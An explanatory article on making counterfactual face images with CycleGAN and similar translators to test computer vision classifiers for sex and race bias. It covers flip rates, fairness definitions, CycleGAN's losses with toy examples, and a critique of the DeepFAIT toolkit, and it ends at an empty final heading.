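# Making counterfactual face images with CycleGAN and other image translators: methods and limits

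## Why researchers edit one attribute of a face

A counterfactual face image is a photograph of a face in which software has changed one trait, such as apparent sex or race, and left the rest alone. Researchers compare a computer vision model's outputs for the original and edited images to find out whether the model treats people differently because of that trait. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) starts from a similar experiment on hiring, in which university faculty judged applications for a lab manager job that were identical except for the name, "John" or "Jennifer", and favoured John.

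In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) tested four commercial image labellers, services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai that return words for what is in a photograph. They collected pictures of people in 129 occupations from the web and used a neural network to redraw each face in seven versions, from strongly feminine through neutral to strongly masculine. They pasted back only the facial skin, so hair, clothes and background stayed the same. For each label, they counted how often it came up at each of the seven steps, divided by the count for the neutral face, and fitted a straight line. A slope of zero means the apparent sex of the face makes no difference to the label, and a negative slope means the label comes up more often on feminine faces.

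"Scientist" had a slope of +0.254 at IBM, meaning that each unit towards the masculine end of a scale from −2 to 2 raised the label's frequency by about a quarter of its level on the neutral face. "Secretary" had a slope of −0.14 at Google and −0.273 at Clarifai, and "nurse" had small negative slopes at Google, Amazon and IBM. Some labels went against the stereotype, such as "laborer" and "workman", which IBM's service gave slightly more often to the feminine versions. Joo and Kärkkäinen list only labels with a statistically clear slope of more than 0.03 in either direction, so their lists don't show how many labels never changed.

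Sex is the *sensitive attribute* here, a trait, like race or skin tone, that should not affect a model's output in the task at hand. A gender classifier is supposed to react to apparent sex, so an auditor would test whether skin tone affects its output instead. The edit changes a *perceived attribute*, the race, sex or age that viewers or a classifier read from a face, which may differ from what the person is or reports. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with the Venus de Milo, which onlookers readily call female although it is a block of marble.

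The original and its edited version form a *counterfactual pair* if they differ only in the sensitive attribute, or at least if the researcher means them to. Anything else that changes between the two images and could itself change the output is a *confounder*. The usual summary of a test is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the model gives two different answers. With $M$ for the model, $x_i$ for an original and $x_i'$ for its edited version, the flip rate over $n$ pairs is

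$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[M(x_i) \neq M(x_i')]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they agree.

A flip rate measures how often labels change, but not in which direction. Suppose an edit makes 100 faces more feminine, and 10 lose the label "scientist" while none gains it. The flip rate is 10%. It is also 10% if five faces lose the label and five gain it, though that looks more like an unstable model than a preference for men. The slopes in *Gender Slopes* show the direction, as does the average change in score in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019). However, changes in opposite directions cancel out in both measures.

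### What real photographs leave open

An auditor could instead compare a model's results on unedited photographs of people from different groups. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this in *Gender Shades*, testing three commercial gender classifiers on the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The classifiers misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. The pattern held within the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in pose and lighting, but they warned that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

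Photographs of two groups differ in hair, background, lighting and camera as well as in skin, and a model may respond to any of these. Balakrishnan and colleagues call studies that compare such photographs *observational*, because the investigator doesn't control which traits occur together. An *experimental* study varies one trait and holds the others fixed.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, assembled a near-copy of the parliament portraits and sorted the women by hair length. They put 72% of the dark-skinned women in the short-haired group, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women. IBM's classifier correctly classified 92% of the dark-skinned women with long hair but only 75% of those with short hair. Nobody could tell from these figures alone whether the classifier was responding to skin, hair or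 something else.

Muthukumar and colleagues lightened the skin in pictures of 212 dark-skinned women by two methods, and at most nine women went from wrongly to correctly classified. To test the role of hair, they cropped it out. IBM's service could not work on such tight crops, so they trained new classifiers. A gap remained. With features from one IBM network, accuracy was about 66% for dark-skinned women and 80% for light-skinned women. This shows that a gap can arise without hair, but not that IBM's own classifier ignored hair, since the cropped faces went to different classifiers.

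Balakrishnan and colleagues varied hair length on synthetic faces and found that it did affect the errors of the two gender classifiers they tested, as did age and facial hair. Skin colour did not, although an observational comparison of the same classifiers had suggested that it did. The two experiments therefore gave somewhat different results for hair, but both found that skin tone by itself has little effect. These findings are compatible with the error rates in *Gender Shades*, which describe who gets misclassified. A company deciding whether to sell a classifier needs to know that. Researchers use edited pairs for a different purpose, to find out which feature of the image produces the error.

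### Group, individual and counterfactual fairness

Comparing error rates and comparing edited pairs correspond to different definitions of fairness. *Group fairness* compares statistics across groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires the same share of each group to get the favourable outcome, while equality of opportunity requires this only among the people in each group who merit that outcome.

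In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) use an imaginary bank to show that comparing approval rates between groups can miss differences in treatment. The bank lends to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and to a random 30% of purple applicants. It satisfies demographic parity because the approval rates are equal, yet it applies different rules to the two groups. They propose running the software on each application, changing only the applicant's race, and running it again. They then report the share of applications for which the decision changes, which is the flip rate for loans.

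Their pair test is a version of *individual fairness*, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues first stated in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). It requires a classifier to treat similar individuals similarly. The difference between two people's outcomes may be no larger than the distance between the two people on a similarity scale suited to the task. Dwork and colleagues concede that finding a justified scale is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. The pair test avoids this difficulty by stipulating that two images that differ only in the sensitive attribute are equivalent for the task, so the model should give both the same answer.

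A model can pass this test and still fail on group fairness. Suppose a classifier relies on hair length, and the edit changes the face but not the hair. The classifier gives both images the same answer, but it still treats the sexes differently across a population in which more women than men have long hair. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) addresses this case and adds a separate flip rate for edits of hair length, which it treats as correlated with sex but not caused by it.

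*Counterfactual fairness*, as Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it, asks for more than a matched pair. Given everything known about a person, the chance of each possible output must be the same as it would have been had the person's sensitive attribute been different. Write $S$ for the sensitive attribute, $W$ for the person's other recorded features, $U$ for background factors that nobody observed and $R$ for the model's output. Then for every output $r$ and every alternative value $s'$,

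$$P(R_{S \leftarrow s}(U) = r \mid W = w, S = s) = P(R_{S \leftarrow s'}(U) = r \mid W = w, S = s)$$

The arrow stands for an intervention, which forces $S$ to take a value. Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model, a set of equations specifying which variables influence which. The calculation first infers the background factors from what is known about the person, then sets the attribute to its new value and recomputes everything the attribute influences, including the output.

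That last step separates this definition from the loan test. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer who sets prices by whether a car is red. Aggressive drivers like red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The pricing formula doesn't use race, so changing only the race entry never changes the price, and the flip rate is zero. Under the causal definition, the formula fails because changing the driver's race also changes the likely colour of the car, and with it the price.

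Tests on face images usually use the name without the causal model. Joo and Kärkkäinen give a formula much like the one above, but no equations for how sex or race affects the other features of a photograph. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, criticise both *Gender Slopes* and the work of Denton and colleagues for this omission. They argue that if youth influences hair colour, making a face older should also turn the hair grey, so an edit that ages the skin but leaves the hair brown is not the counterfactual. Their own method requires assuming a causal graph. Most image tests are closer to a simpler requirement from Galhotra and colleagues, that changing the attribute alone should not change the output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, list this separately as causal fairness.

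### The models under test

What counts as a different answer depends on the kind of model. An *attribute classifier* predicts whether a face has some trait. Denton and colleagues tested one that detects smiles. It gives a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns the score into yes or no, so a researcher can count how often the answer changes or measure how much the score changes.

An *identity classifier* picks one name from a fixed list of people. In *Fairness Testing of Deep Image Classification with Adequacy Metrics*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) worked with face recognition networks, including one for VGGFace, a collection of celebrity photographs sorted by name. For an identity classifier, a flip means that the edited face gets another person's name, which is evidence of bias only if the face still shows the same person.

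*Face verification* works without a list. The system takes two images and decides whether they show one person. A recognition network turns each face into a *face embedding*, a list of numbers (256 or 128 of them in the networks that Muthukumar and colleagues used), and its training pushes images of one person towards similar lists. A common measure of similarity for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

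$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the system declares a match. The system can match two different people (a false match) or reject two photographs of one person (a false non-match), and raising the threshold makes false matches less common but false non-matches more common. Hairstyle affects accuracy here too, and *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) identifies it as one of the main causes of lower accuracy for women. Because a verifier compares two photographs, a fairness test has to edit both photographs of a person in the same way and check whether the decision stays the same. Editing only one measures how much the edit reduces the face's resemblance to the person.

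The flip rate is hard to define for models that describe an image in free text, because some differences between captions matter and others don't. Galhotra and colleagues handle such outputs with a function that assigns each pair a distance between 0 and 1, but someone who knows the task has to supply the function. The flip rate is easier to define for the commercial labellers, because each label is either present or absent.

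### Why the edit is hard in an image

Changing one attribute is easy in a table of data. If a loan application has a cell for race, the tester replaces that value and leaves income and savings unchanged. A small colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels has no such cell, only 49,152 numbers that each give the strength of one colour at one point. Viewers infer race and sex from patterns spread over the whole face, and the same pixels also show the person's expression, age and identity, as well as the lighting.

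Researchers can change skin tone alone with arithmetic, within limits. Muthukumar and colleagues identified the skin pixels by their colour and shifted their brightness so that the most common value matched a new target. The results did not always look natural, so they also used a slower method that adjusts the full spread of skin brightness. They did not try to edit hairstyles because they knew of no good way to change one and keep everything else the same. Changing apparent sex or race also means changing the shape of features. No simple rule can do this, so researchers use neural networks that learn from examples what faces look like.

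Many of these are *generative adversarial networks*, or GANs. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. In the basic version, the generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated images and learns to tell them apart. The generator uses the discriminator's output to learn to produce images that pass as real, while the discriminator keeps learning to detect them. If training goes well, the generated faces look like the photographs in the training set. To edit a face, researchers can shift the random numbers in a direction associated with the trait they want, or build a generator that starts from a photograph instead.

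A network that learns from photographs also learns which traits tend to occur together in them. To test a smile classifier, Shukla made more feminine and more masculine versions of a face with StyleGAN2, a widely used face generator. The feminine versions also had darker lipstick and exaggerated smiles, and the masculine ones had older, more wrinkled skin. If the classifier's output differs between two such versions, the bigger smile may be the cause. The edit therefore reintroduces the confounder it was meant to remove. There is a separate dispute over whether anyone can change race or sex alone. To move faces from one racial group to another, Zhang and colleagues used CycleGAN, which trains two generators on two unmatched sets of photographs.

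## How CycleGAN learns to translate between two sets of faces

A network can learn to edit images from pairs that show the same picture before and after the change. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, trained their system pix2pix on such pairs, for example the outline of an object and a photograph of the same object. Training penalised pixel-by-pixel differences between each output and the correct image. There is no correct image for a change of race, because nobody has a photograph of the same person as a member of another race. Kumar, Satyadharma and Singh (2025), in *Paired and Unpaired Image to Image Translation using Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that horses and zebras pose the same problem, since no horse has a zebra counterpart.

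Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) proposed CycleGAN in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. It needs two sets of images, but no information about which image in one set belongs with which in the other. They tried it on Monet's paintings and landscape photographs, on horses and zebras, and on summer and winter views of Yosemite. With faces, set A might hold photographs that a dataset labels African and set B photographs that it labels Caucasian, as in *Exploring Racial Bias within Face Recognition via per-subject Adversarially-Enabled Data Augmentation* by Yucer, Akçay and colleagues (2020). CycleGAN's only information about race is the division into two sets, so it can also learn any other difference between them.

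CycleGAN dates from 2017. Face editing has since moved to GANs that handle many attributes at once, and then to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps (Huang, Luo and colleagues, *AttDiff-GAN*, 2026). Popular editors now follow written instructions, but Nair, Pandit and Kerner tested six of them in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) and found that all six also made unrequested changes.

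### One training step

CycleGAN consists of four networks. Two are *translators*, which turn an image from one set into an image that looks as if it came from the other. $G$ translates from A to B, and $F$ from B to A. The other two are discriminators. $D_B$ scores how much an image looks like a real photograph from B, with 1 for real and 0 for fake, and $D_A$ does the same for A.

A training step starts with two unmatched faces, $x$ from set A and $y$ from set B.

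1. $G$ translates $x$ into $G(x)$, which should look like a face from B.
2. $D_B$ scores $G(x)$.
3. $F$ translates $G(x)$ back, giving a reconstruction $F(G(x))$.
4. The training program compares the reconstruction with $x$, pixel by pixel.

The program also runs the process in the other direction, starting with $y$. $F$ translates $y$ into $F(y)$, $D_A$ scores it, $G$ translates it back, and the program compares $G(F(y))$ with $y$. It then adjusts the two translators slightly to improve their outputs' scores and bring the reconstructions closer to the originals. It also updates the discriminators, using the newest translations and a store of 50 earlier ones, which keeps the networks from oscillating during training.

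After training, an auditor needs only $G$ to translate faces from A to B. The developers' *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that $G$ has no random input, so it can produce only one edited version of each face.

### Adversarial and cycle-consistency losses

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. The *adversarial loss* for $G$ and its discriminator is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_B) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_B(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_B(G(x)))]$$

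where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the photographs in a set. $D_B$ makes this number larger by scoring real faces near 1 and translated faces near 0. $G$ makes it smaller by producing faces that score high.

In practice, Zhu and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squares because training was more stable and the images were better. In this least-squares version, $G$ minimises the average of $(D_B(G(x)) - 1)^2$. A translated face with a score of 0.3 has a loss of 0.49, and one with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01. $D_B$ minimises the average of $(D_B(y) - 1)^2$ plus the average of $D_B(G(x))^2$.

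This kind of training is called *distribution matching* because it favors a translator whose outputs, taken together, are statistically indistinguishable from the target set. Nothing in the formula ties $G(x)$ to the particular face $x$, so $G$ could turn each person in A into an unrelated person from B and still fully satisfy the training objective. In practice, the adversarial loss alone often led to *mode collapse*, in which every input produces the same output.

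The *cycle-consistency loss* supplies the missing tie. It is the penalty for failing to recover the original image after translating it to the other set and back:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1\big]$$

The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. $F$ can rebuild $x$ only if $G(x)$ contains information about $x$, though that information may be in a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice. Kumar and colleagues also tried squared differences here, but absolute differences gave more realistic images on all three of their datasets.

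The full objective adds these parts together:

$$\mathcal{L}(G, F, D_A, D_B) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G, D_B) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F, D_A) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G, F)$$

The translators minimise the objective while the discriminators maximise it. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of faithful reconstruction relative to convincing translation, and Zhu and colleagues used $\lambda = 10$ in all their experiments.

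As a toy example, suppose that each image is a single brightness value, that A is {0.2, 0.3, 0.4}, and that B is {0.6, 0.7, 0.8}. Let $G(x) = x + 0.4$. Its outputs on A are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so no discriminator could tell them from B. Let $F(y) = y - 0.35$, which is slightly different from the inverse of $G$. Starting from A, $G$ maps 0.2 to 0.6 and $F$ maps 0.6 back to 0.25, an error of 0.05. Starting from B, $F$ maps 0.6 to 0.25 and $G$ maps 0.25 back to 0.65, also an error of 0.05. The other values give the same errors, so the cycle-consistency loss is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. With a weight of 10, it adds 10 × 0.10 = 1.0 to the objective.

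The adversarial loss also penalizes $F$, because $F$'s outputs (0.25, 0.35 and 0.45) never match a value in A, so $D_A$ can learn to distinguish them from real values. Changing $F$ to $y - 0.4$ would remove both problems, although this is not the only pair of rules with a perfect score.

### The identity-mapping loss

For two of their tasks, turning paintings into photographs and giving phone pictures of flowers a blurred background, Zhu and colleagues added a third term:

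$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}}(G, F) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(y) - y\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(x) - x\|_1\big]$$

The first half of the identity loss penalises any change $G$ makes to an image already in B. The second half does the same for $F$ with an image from A. "Identity" here has its mathematical sense, a function that returns its input unchanged. The loss compares pixels and does not measure whether two faces belong to the same person.

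Zhu and colleagues added the identity-mapping loss to preserve colour. Without it, the translators could change the tint of an image, and $G$ often turned Monet's daytime scenes into sunset photographs. The developers' *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a worse case, in which a translator inverts the colours early in training and never learns to undo it. The developers recommend this loss as a remedy but warn that it makes the translator more conservative, so the intended change may also be weaker.

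In the toy example, $G(x) = x + 0.4$ turns a value of 0.6 that already belongs to B into 1.0, an error of 0.4. $F$ shifts every value in A by 0.35. The errors sum to 0.75, and with the weight of 5 that Zhu and colleagues gave this term (half the cycle weight), they add 3.75 to the objective, far more than the reconstruction errors did. To avoid the penalty, $G$ would have to brighten dark images and leave bright ones alone, which a network can learn to do but a fixed shift can't. Until the network learns this, the simplest way to reduce the penalty is to change every image less.

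The term is optional, so a study that reports using CycleGAN may have trained with or without it. Yucer and colleagues leave it out of the objective they give for African and Caucasian faces.

Zhu and colleagues took the identity-mapping term from Taigman, Polyak and Wolf (2016), who turned photographs of faces into cartoon avatars in *Unsupervised Cross-Domain Image Generation*. Unlike that term, a separate penalty in the earlier system concerned who the person was. It penalised the difference between a face recognition network's embeddings of the photograph and the avatar. For faces, Taigman and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 100 and the identity-mapping term a weight of 1.

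They also measured what each term contributed, using house numbers that their system redrew as handwritten digits. A classifier correctly identified 90.66% of the redrawn digits. Accuracy fell to 88.40% without the identity-mapping term and to 74.55% without the recognition penalty, which here used a network trained on digits.

CycleGAN has no recognition penalty. Zhu and colleagues count this as a strength, because a method that needs no ready-made measure of similarity works on zebras and landscapes as well as on faces. It is a weakness for a fairness test, because the original and edited faces are supposed to show the same person and no part of the objective measures whether they do. *One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models* (2024) uses all three CycleGAN losses to train a translator built on a diffusion model instead of the original networks.

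### Networks and settings

Each translator shrinks the image with two convolutional layers, passes it through a chain of residual blocks, and then enlarges it again. A residual block computes a correction and adds it to its input, so the translator can easily leave most of a picture unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used six blocks for images of 128 by 128 pixels and nine for images of 256 by 256 or more.

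The discriminators assess overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels rather than the whole picture. A patch covers about 7% of a 256-pixel photograph but about 30% of a 128-pixel one, enough to include several facial features. Isola and colleagues, who had used the same design in pix2pix, describe it as a form of "texture/style loss" because it treats pixels more than a patch apart as independent. They had also tried a discriminator that covered the whole image, but it did worse on street scenes, with 42% of pixels correct compared with 66% for the 70-pixel patches.

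Training ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the photographs, with a batch size of 1. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, stayed at 0.0002 for the first 100 epochs and then fell steadily to zero. The sets were small by current standards. The horse and zebra sets, for example, had 939 and 1,177 photographs.

### What each loss contributes

The loss values are a poor guide to whether training has worked. According to the developers' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the cycle-consistency and identity-mapping losses usually fall while the adversarial losses go up and down. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested CycleGAN on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs paired with label maps, in which the colour of each pixel shows whether it belongs to a road, a car, a building and so on. CycleGAN trained without the pairings, so the researchers could use them to check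 its output.

The researchers scored translations from photograph to labels by comparing the output with the true map. For the opposite direction, they used an existing network to label the generated photograph, then compared those labels with the map that CycleGAN had started from. The table gives the share of pixels labeled correctly and the class overlap, which is the area that the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the kinds of object.

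| Training | Labels to photo: pixels correct | Labels to photo: class overlap | Photo to labels: pixels correct | Photo to labels: class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle-consistency loss alone | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial loss alone | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Both (CycleGAN) | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| pix2pix, trained on pairs | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

The cycle-consistency loss alone fails because it doesn't require the outputs to resemble the other set. Two translators that copied their input would have a cycle error of zero.

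With the adversarial loss alone, the model produced the same label map for every photograph, yet it labelled nearly as many pixels correctly as the full method. A single map can get half the pixels right, presumably because roads and buildings tend to lie in the same parts of a street scene. Class overlap is a better measure of this failure, and adding the cycle-consistency loss more than doubles the overlap score, from 0.07 to 0.16.

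Zhu and colleagues conclude that both losses are critical. Their results support this strongly for translating photos to labels, but less so for labels to photos, where a version that checked the cycle in only one direction slightly beat the full method (0.55 against 0.52 for per-pixel accuracy). That version collapsed when translating photos to labels. The experiment also did not test faces directly. It shows that the cycle-consistency loss helps to keep a car in the same place, which is a much coarser requirement than keeping a person recognisable.

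### Colour, shape and unfamiliar content

Zhu and colleagues report that CycleGAN often succeeds at changing colour and texture but had little success changing geometry. When used to turn dogs into cats, it made only minimal changes to the dogs. They suspect the cause is the design of the translators, which they had chosen for changes of appearance. In *CycleGAN*, the guide to their code, Zhu and Park advise using two sets with similar visual content and say that translating between cats and dogs "completely fails".

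This suggests that CycleGAN will change the skin colour of a face more readily than its bone structure. That is an inference, since none of these experiments translated one group of people into another. If it is right, an auditor who trains CycleGAN on two racial groups may get much the same faces in a different skin tone. A model $M$ that gives the same output for both versions would then have passed a test of skin tone, but the auditor still wouldn't know how it responds to the shape of the nose or jaw. However, two human faces differ in shape far less than a dog and a cat do, so the problem may be milder than the animal pictures suggest.

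There is little evidence from face editing. In a user study for *StarGAN* (2017), a later translator, people compared edits of celebrity photographs by several methods and chose the best. CycleGAN got 20.0% of the votes for hair colour, 16.6% for sex and 13.3% for age. This order fits the inference, but vote shares also depend on how well the competing methods did at each task. *Modular Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) says CycleGAN preserves the person's identity and changes only specific regions of the face, a judgement based on looking at sample images.

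CycleGAN can also fail on content that was missing from its training photographs. It went wrong on a picture of a man riding a horse because it had trained on wild horses and zebras without riders. By the same reasoning, a translator trained only on faces without glasses or headscarves might distort these items, and the distortion could change the output of $M$. An auditor can guard against this by testing only faces that resemble the training photographs, but the result then applies only to such faces.

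## How translated faces are used to test and repair a classifier

Zhang and colleagues built DeepFAIT, a public toolkit that uses pairs of original and translated faces to test a classifier and then retrain it. They call a face $x$ *unfair* if $M(x) \neq M(G(x))$. They formally define a model as fair only if no such face exists, a standard any real classifier is unlikely to meet. Their experiments instead use a fairness score, which is the share of test faces whose classification stays the same after translation, or 1 minus the flip rate.

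They trained the sex translators on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and the race translators on BUPT-Transferface, which Yucer and colleagues had also used. In training the race translators, they matched each face with one of the same sex, so that a discriminator could not use sex to tell the two sets apart. For the sex translators, they matched faces by race, but it is unclear how, because none of CelebA's 40 labels for each face is for race. The matching does not balance anything else, such as age or lighting.

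Zhang and colleagues tested two classifiers. One identifies faces from among the 2,622 people in VGGFace with 97.28% accuracy. The other sorts the faces in FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, into nine age groups with 96.08% accuracy.

### A different identity-mapping loss

The training objective has the same parts as the one that Zhu and colleagues used for paintings, and the same weights, 5 for the identity-mapping loss and 10 for the cycle-consistency loss. However, the identity-mapping loss for $G$ that Zhang and colleagues print is

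$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|G(x) - x\|\big]$$

while the original is the average of $\|G(y) - y\|_1$. The original concerns faces that already belong to B, which $G$ has no reason to change. A good translator can bring it to zero and still change the faces from A as much as necessary. The printed version concerns the very faces that $G$ is supposed to change. It is zero only if $G$ copies its input, so it works directly against the adversarial loss.

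The toy example with single brightness values shows how strong this effect can be. Set A was {0.2, 0.3, 0.4} and set B was {0.6, 0.7, 0.8}, so a translator that matches the other set must shift its inputs by 0.4 on average. With a weight of 5, the printed loss adds 2.0 for each translator, or 4.0 in all. If both translators copied their inputs instead, the printed loss would be zero and the least-squares adversarial losses would total at most 2, provided the discriminators' scores stay between 0 and 1, so copying would give a lower total loss than translating.

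Photographs of two groups of people differ less than these numbers do, so the edit is likely to be weaker rather than absent. A weaker edit probably causes fewer flips, which makes the tested model look fairer. The printed loss also discourages changes to the background and lighting, which is an advantage, but it penalises a changed pixel equally whether it shows skin or wallpaper.

The formula may be a misprint, because the cycle-consistency loss in the same paper also lacks the subtraction of the original image and, taken literally, would favour blank reconstructions. But Zhang and colleagues also explain the identity-mapping loss in words, as a way to make the generated image "identical with the raw one". Interpreting their flip rates would require checking which version their code uses.

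### When a flip is the right answer

In software testing, a *test oracle* is a rule for deciding whether an output is correct. Chen and colleagues note that oracles are harder to design for fairness tests, because the tester has to consider outputs for different groups together. The flip rule is a simple oracle that treats every change of answer as a fault in the model, which makes sense only if the right answer is the same for $x$ and $G(x)$.

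The flip rule, which counts a changed prediction as unfair, may not suit an identity classifier. If the translator $G$ has also changed the features that show who the person is, an accurate classifier should give another name, and would be scored as unfair. A classifier that missed the change would count as fair, and one that gave every photograph the same name would get a perfect fairness score.

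Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CycleGAN may alter the lighting and, as Yucer and colleagues had already reported, features that encode identity. They don't estimate how often this happens, so we can't tell from their results how many of the flips on VGGFace were correct because the translated face looked like a different person.

The problem would remain even if the translator changed only apparent sex or skin tone, because both help make a celebrity recognisable. If an edit turns a pale man on the list into a dark-skinned woman, the photograph no longer shows him, however similar the nose and jaw. The classifier also learned its 2,622 people from unedited photographs, so the test has the same weakness as a verification test that edits only one of the two photographs.

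The flip rule suits the age classifier better, since changing someone's sex or race should not change the correct age group. The rule can still mislead if the translator adds or removes wrinkles. The predicted age group may also flip after a very slight change if the face is near the boundary between two groups.

### Finding the neurons behind the flips

Zhang and colleagues next looked for the neurons connected with unfair answers. Each neuron in the network outputs a number, called its activation. For each training face, they recorded how much each neuron's activation differed between $x$ and $G(x)$. They then used the Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether these differences tended to be larger in the pairs that had flipped or in those that had not.

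The test ranks all $N$ differences from smallest to largest. Let $n_0$ be the number of pairs with the same answer and $R_0$ the sum of their ranks, and let $n_1$ and $R_1$ be the same quantities for the flipped pairs. The test statistic is

$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)}\left(\frac{R_0^2}{n_0} + \frac{R_1^2}{n_1}\right) - 3(N+1)$$

$H$ is close to zero if the two groups are evenly mixed in the ranking, and it grows as they separate. Suppose there are six pairs, the three consistent pairs have ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the three flipped pairs have ranks 4, 5 and 6. The rank sums are 6 and 15, and $H$ is 3.86. Zhang and colleagues use a significance level of 5%, at which a neuron counts as "fairness-related" if $H$ exceeds about 3.84. (That threshold is accurate only for much larger samples.)

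In the last hidden layer of the VGGFace network, 3,471 of the 4,096 neurons passed the test for race and 3,272 passed for sex. In one of the earlier layers, all 512 passed for race. Chance alone would produce about 205 passes in a layer of 4,096, so the results aren't just noise. But a test that selects 85% of a layer does little to narrow the search for relevant neurons. Sample size probably explains much of the high pass rate. For a given degree of separation between the groups, $H$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, so with enough faces, even neurons that respond slightly differently to the two groups pass.

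The size of $H$ is more informative. Most neurons had fairly low values, but a few had very high ones, up to 9,309 for race and 646 for sex. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that only a small percentage of neurons are strongly related to fairness.

Even a high value doesn't show that a neuron responds to race. The network computes its answer from the activations in the last hidden layer, so some of those activations must change whenever the answer flips. If changes in lighting or identity caused the flips, the test would select the neurons that respond to those changes.

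### Measuring how thorough a test is

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its coverage, such as the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Zhang and colleagues propose an equivalent for pairs of faces. They compare the activations of the selected neurons for $x$ and $G(x)$ in five ways. For a whole layer, they measure the overlap between the sets of active neurons, the cosine similarity of the activations, or the agreement in their rank order. For a single neuron, they measure the absolute or relative difference. They divide the range of each measure into 1,000 bins and report the share of bins that contain at least one pair.

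To see whether coverage is related to fairness, they made 40 altered copies of the VGGFace network, for example by adding noise to or shuffling its weights, and tested the copies on pairs edited for sex. Their fairness scores ranged from 64.37% to 89.10%. Among pairs that did not flip, coverage rose with the fairness score on the three layer measures (correlations of at least 0.85) and fell on the two single-neuron measures (correlations of −0.69 and −0.90).

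These copies differ more in stability than in bias. There is no particular reason for random damage to make a network favour men or women, yet flip rates among the copies ranged from about 11% to 36%, while accuracy varied only from 94.00% to 97.28%. The correlations therefore suggest that coverage can indicate how easily a network's output changes, but they don't show that it can distinguish a biased network from an unstable one.

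Zhang and colleagues also report that coverage rises when they add unfair pairs to a set of 10,000 fair ones. For sex on VGGFace, coverage by cosine similarity rose from 61.0% to 78.6%. But adding pairs of any kind cannot lower coverage, so the comparison would need a second set enlarged by the same number of fair pairs.

### Retraining on unfair samples

To repair a classifier, Zhang and colleagues needed many pairs of faces on which its answers differed. They took pairs on which $M$ gave the same answer and added the same small disturbance to both images, in up to ten rounds, to make the answers differ. One of their three methods uses the gradient, which shows how the model's error would respond to a change in each pixel, and alters only the pixels where the gradient has the same sign for both images. The other two use random pixel changes and Gaussian noise.

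They then trained the FairFace age classifier further on 10% of the unfair samples that the gradient method had produced. Accuracy fell by at most 1.44 points. Samples spread evenly over the range of cosine similarity improved fairness more than randomly selected samples did, by 5.15% for race and 4.08% for sex. Samples spread evenly by the overlap of active neurons did worse than randomly selected ones, by 1.16% for race and 1.73% for sex.

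The validation set for these figures contained only unfair samples, 5,000 from the original test photographs and 5,000 from each of the three methods of disturbance. Testing on such a set can show how many old flips have disappeared, but not whether retraining has caused new flips on pairs that used to be consistent. Detecting new flips requires measuring the flip rate on a fresh random sample of faces before and after the repair.

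Zhang and colleagues report these results only for the age classifier. The same repair would be hard to justify for the VGGFace classifier, because it would teach the network to attach a person's name to a face that may look like somebody else's. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) also combines a method for finding the faulty parts of a network with one for repairing them.

### Flips, scores and errors

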